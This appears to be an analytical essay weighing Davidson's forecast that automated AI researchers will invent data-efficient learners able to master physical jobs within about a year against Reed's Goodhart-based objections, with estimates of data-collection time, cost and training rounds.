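Language models have learned to steer robot arms with very little physical data, but they are still slow and clumsy. Davidson's forecast doesn't depend on such models getting better at it. In the September 2026 essay for Forethought, Davidson argues that automated researchers will invent a much more efficient learner, which will then pick up other jobs quickly. The argument has three steps:

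1. Automated researchers will find learning methods that need as little data as people do, or less.
2. Those methods will work on physical tasks, even though the researchers developed them on digital ones.
3. AI companies can gather the data that each job still requires within months.

Davidson concludes that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within about a year of a software intelligence explosion. Reed, writing four months earlier, disputes every step of this argument. Reed's title, *The Goodhart Singularity*, refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Reed expects an isolated AI to raise its test scores without getting much better at real work.

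### Routes to a better learning method

Davidson describes four routes to an efficient learner and expects some combination of them to work. One is to improve how networks learn when they start from random weights. Human learning shows that far greater efficiency is possible, but Davidson is unsure that this route would be enough, because it is unclear how much language models' learning efficiency has improved.

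Another is in-context learning, which GEN-1.5 and S1 already use to copy a demonstration. In Davidson's version, the fixed weights would hold a general procedure for learning, and the AI would keep whatever it learned on the job in its working memory. Davidson thinks this memory would have to store the network's internal codes instead of words. That would suit manual work, since it is hard to describe in words how a screw thread feels as it starts to strip.

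AI could also produce synthetic data by elaborating on a few real records or by simulating a workplace. This reduces the real data needed even if the learner gets no more out of each example. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, because the world is far more complex than any simulator. Their objection is too sweeping, since simulated practice has worked very well for walking, but it does apply to handling rusty valves and soft objects.

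Finally, if deep learning itself can't become efficient enough, automated researchers could search for a replacement by trying many approaches at once.

The four routes could easily fail together, because they all depend on automated researchers having good ideas about learning. If each had a 40% chance of success and the chances were independent, at least one would succeed 87% of the time. Their shared dependence makes the real chance lower.

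Reed doubts that AI companies have ever been good at improving sample efficiency. Models now need much less computing power to reach a given level, but Reed credits most of that to better data. Patel agrees in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, and notes that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Patel reasons that catching up would be harder if training tricks were driving progress, because a competitor can copy data by questioning a public model but can't copy training tricks that way.

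This record partly reflects a lack of effort. When qlabs.sh tried, it reached its tenfold saving within a few weeks, though only on a small scale.

AI has also begun to improve training methods. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) describes POISE, a system in which AI agents propose changes to a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models, test them and use the results to decide what to try next. The agents found better versions of the algorithm, but most tests were in mathematics, so it isn't yet clear how well the changes work elsewhere. POISE also started from a good human design, whereas Davidson's forecast may require a new kind of learner. Reed told Transformer that automated researchers will probably be worse at inventing new paradigms than at other research.

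Davidson accepts a version of this problem and calls it a paradigm tax. Today's models understand current AI methods because they have read millions of posts and programs about them. Nobody will have written about a method an AI has just invented, and an inefficient learner can't master it from a handful of papers. The AI could write many varied examples for its successor, but this takes time and computing power.

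Davidson expects such data problems to slow the explosion but not stop it. If it would otherwise take four months to get from human-level to somewhat superhuman AI and one more month to reach superintelligence, the slowdown might stretch the first step to six months and the second to one and a half. Davidson would be surprised if the total time more than doubled.

One reader of Forethought's essay suspected that good research judgement requires roughly human sample efficiency, because researchers must keep judging new methods from few examples. If so, the explosion might not get far until someone has already found an efficient learner, which is what the explosion was supposed to produce.

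### Learning methods and trained models

Davidson argues that a learning method can transfer to new tasks even when the network it produces does not. Critics of fast automation often point out that trained networks do badly outside their training, and Davidson agrees but thinks this misses the point. AlphaZero's method can learn either chess or Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. People use a brain that evolved for life on the savanna to study string theory. Engineers developed the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control.

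At Google DeepMind, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) found similar transfer in a learning rule that a computer had discovered. They used a network, called a meta-network, to determine how game-playing programs adjusted their weights after each stretch of play. Its outputs were random at first. The researchers trained a large population of these programs, each in its own game, and repeatedly changed the meta-network so that the programs would learn better.

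A learning rule discovered on 57 Atari games also worked on two unfamiliar sets of games with very different images and controls. Performance improved as the researchers added more games and more varied ones. An earlier project, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, had used only toy problems to find a rule that also worked on Atari games.

All of this transfer was from one kind of software to another, and moving to robots has usually been harder. According to *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, readjusting a reinforcement-learning algorithm's settings to switch it from video games to robotics takes a lot of effort, expertise and computing power. The paper presents Dreamer as a general algorithm that avoids this readjustment. Dreamer is also one of the best examples for Davidson's side, because researchers developed it on simulated tasks and games, and Wu's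 four-legged robot then used it to learn to walk in an hour.

So learning methods seem to transfer to the physical world, but it is less clear that their efficiency does. AlphaZero needed tens of millions of games of self-play. The Transformer works in robots, but the best robot models still train on hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings. These examples show that one method can learn many things given enough data for each, but Davidson's argument requires a method that can learn physical tasks from little data.

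According to learning theory, a learner is efficient partly because its assumptions fit the task, so training on digital tasks could encourage assumptions that don't fit physical ones. On a computer, a program can usually undo a mistake, read the exact state of a file and get the same result from the same command. A learner that relied on these regularities might learn to use accounting software very quickly but be slow to learn how to fix a leaking pipe.

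The human example is weaker evidence here than it first appears, because the brain evolved for physical work before people used it for abstract work. An AI developed in a data centre would have to transfer its learning ability from abstract work to physical work.

### Judging a method without the real tasks

Reed asks how automated researchers would know they had found a good general learner without real problems to test it on. Test results are often misleading. On SWE-Bench, a set of software repair tasks, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. An AI that can see only the grader's score could raise that score for a long time without writing more usable code.

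Davidson's answer is to test for transfer directly:

1. Develop a learning method on some digital tasks, such as coding and maths.
2. Try it on very different digital tasks, such as playing World of Warcraft or using badly designed government software, and on a few physical ones.
3. If it learns these slowly, change the method and repeat.

A method that works across such varied software probably doesn't depend on some quirk of coding or maths. AI companies could also build virtual tasks that resemble real jobs. Davidson adds that brains were never selected for their ability to do physics, whereas a company can measure how well a method transfers to the tasks it wants done and keep adjusting it.

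Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, asked AI agents to write parts of learning algorithms, such as the rule for updating a network's weights. The researchers let each agent experiment on some datasets, then scored its algorithm on others it had never seen. None of the three open models tested outperformed the standard algorithms overall. By the usual formula for Elo ratings, the standard algorithms would beat those of the best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, in about 64% of comparisons on the visible datasets and 70% on the hidden ones.

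That small drop is what Reed would predict, although the three models date from 2025 and are far weaker than the best current ones. But the same project supports Davidson's remedy. Goldie and colleagues had another model rewrite an agent's instructions 30 times, using between 1 and 30 different tasks. More tasks led to better results on hidden datasets, with a small gain even in fields that the process had left out. Results on visible datasets showed no steady trend, so they would not have revealed the improvement.

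Hidden digital tests can therefore reveal whether a method has merely adapted to its practice problems, but not whether it has adapted to digital tasks in general. This is why the few physical tasks in Davidson's second step are so important.

Those tests need not take long. Suppose a company has 50 promising methods and tries each on 20 unfamiliar manual tasks, with a limit of ten hours per task. The tests would take

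50 × 20 × 10 = 10,000 robot hours,

which 100 robots working round the clock could finish in just over four days. Repairs and resetting the tasks would add to this. Ten hours is enough because a learner as efficient as a person should make obvious progress in that time, and the company can drop any method that doesn't.

If the company kept choosing winners on the same 20 tasks, it would eventually favor methods that happened to suit them, so it would need new tasks for every round. These are easy to find for manual skills, since a hardware shop sells thousands of things to fit, cut and fasten. Reed's objection is much harder to answer for the skill of running a large company, because nobody can set up 20 realistic companies and see the results within days. For physical skills, the objection means that a data centre isn't enough by itself, but one with a large workshop next door might be.

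### When the relevant data does not exist

Reed's central claim is that people and AIs get good at what they practise. As evidence, Reed cites Mechanize, a firm that builds practice environments for AI companies. Mechanize says each environment takes an engineer about a week to build and fixes one observed failure in a leading model. This suggests that current models gain skills piecemeal, and Reed sees no reason why automating AI research would change that.

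Outside programming, most jobs also lack records to practise on. Reed compares training on written descriptions of a job to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Better sample efficiency wouldn't help, because it multiplies the value of the data a learner has. A method that learns 1,000 times as much from each hour of data could learn as much from ten hours as today's methods do from 10,000, but it would still learn nothing if there were no data.

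This is a good argument against an AI that never leaves the data centre, but a weaker one against Davidson, who expects companies to collect new data after the explosion. Today's datasets may not include ten hours of work on pipe joints, but a plumber could record that next week. The results on minimum data also suggest that a learner that already knows what to look for can learn a great deal from its first few hours of contact with the physical world.

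Reed also argues that some data can't exist before an AI enters the market, because it depends on how millions of people will react to what the AI does. Reed compares this to preparing for Twilight Imperium, a twelve-hour board game in which weeks of planning become useless within minutes, once the other players start to move. The argument applies to selling a product or negotiating a treaty, but not to plumbing, because pipes don't react to the plumber's plans. It applies partly to nursing, since a patient being lifted may be frightened or pull away.

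Companies might refuse to share their data, because their know-how is what sets them apart. In Davidson's example, three suppliers to the sandwich industry each earn $1 a year. If all three sold their data to an AI company, the industry's profit would rise to $9, or $3 each. But if only two sold, the profit would be $5, and the third supplier could demand $4 of it because nobody could do without its product. Each supplier would therefore rather be the one that holds out, so the deal could collapse. Davidson still expects most companies to agree, either for a high price or on condition that the AI trained on their data works only for them.

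Secrecy is an obstacle in chip manufacturing, where only a few companies know how to do the work. It is barely an obstacle in plumbing, cleaning or warehouse work, because an AI company can hire people who already have the skills. Reed acknowledges in a footnote that AI companies could build factories and pay the workers to wear cameras and motion sensors, but argues that this would be expensive and would tie the pace of progress to the physical economy. The size of that slowdown can be calculated.

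### From hours of data to months of work

Davidson estimates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, AI would get about 300 years of experience. These are working years. At eight hours a day with no days off, the recordings would total nearly a million hours.

| Hours of data a skill needs | Time for 1,000 people to record them | People needed to finish in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
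| 100 | 6 minutes | 1 |
| 10,000 | Just over a day | 42 |
| 1 million | About four months | About 4,200 |
| 100 million | 34 years | About 417,000 |

A learner that needs 100 hours of physical data is 100 times as efficient as one that needs 10,000, but this saves only about a day. So below about 10,000 hours, sample efficiency hardly affects how long it takes to automate a trade. It begins to matter at around a million hours, and at 100 million it could determine whether automation takes months or decades.

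At the $20 an hour assumed earlier, collecting a million hours of data for each of 1,000 skills would cost $20 billion, while collecting 10,000 hours for each would cost $200 million. Transformer reports that AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data and tens of billions on computing. An industry that expects to automate much of the economy could therefore afford even the larger sum.

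The data may also come from work that people are doing anyway. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* expects AI to direct manual workers before robots can replace them. Workers would wear phones or other devices with cameras and microphones, and the AI would advise them as they worked. Its rough guess is that this could raise physical output about tenfold, including the gains from better management and from office workers moving into physical jobs. If so, employers would have a reason to pay for the recording even if they didn't want to train robots.

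But recordings of people won't be enough. They usually leave out forces, and they don't show the mistakes that a particular robot will make. A company has to train the robot, let it try the job, find out why it fails, and correct the data or the method before it tries again. These rounds happen one after another, so the total time is roughly

T = D/R + r·c,

where D is the number of hours of data needed, R is the number recorded per day, r is the number of rounds and c is the length of each round in days.

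Suppose a skill takes ten rounds of two weeks each, which is 140 days before any recording time is added. With 1,000 people recording, the total is still about 140 days for a skill that needs 100 hours of data, 141 days for one that needs 10,000 hours, and 265 days for one that needs a million. The last skill needs 10,000 times as much data as the first but takes less than twice as long. Recording takes longer than the rounds only when a skill needs more than about 1.1 million hours.

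Reed expects the rounds to be slow. Reed gave Transformer the example of every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera, narrating the job and answering the AI's questions. Reed suspects that the company would need months of recordings just to begin, that the first attempt would fail, and that researchers would then have to learn how to use the new kind of data. Such delays could add several years to an intelligence explosion. Six rounds of six months each, for instance, would take three years.

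This is an informed guess about one of the most complex jobs, and most manual work is simpler. But Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice environments for AI companies, also told Transformer that recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for current methods. Davidson expects a better learner to cope with messy data, as apprentices do. If he is right, such a learner would remove much of the delay that Reed describes.

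A smarter learner should also need fewer rounds, because it can work out more from each failure and try several corrections on different robots at once. But it has less control over how long each round takes. A pressure test shows within minutes whether a pipe joint leaks, so a robot could make and test dozens of joints in a day. If the only way to judge a joint were to see whether it survived a winter, ten rounds would take ten years, however intelligent the robot was.

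Safety can lengthen the rounds too. Transformer cites a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who point out that self-driving cars have developed in a similar way to AlphaZero, but over decades instead of hours. Each round was slow because a car can't safely learn by crashing. Nursing would face similar limits, but a robot plumber could make its early mistakes in a workshop, where they would usually do little harm.

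After one robot has learned a job, companies still have to build the other robots that will do it. *The Industrial Explosion* tentatively estimates that robots directed by abundant AI labour could double in number in about a year at first. At that rate, going from 1,000 capable robots to a million would take about ten years. The paper predicts that the doublings will get faster as robots become easier to make. Even so, for skills that need less than a million hours of data, building the robots would probably take longer than teaching them.
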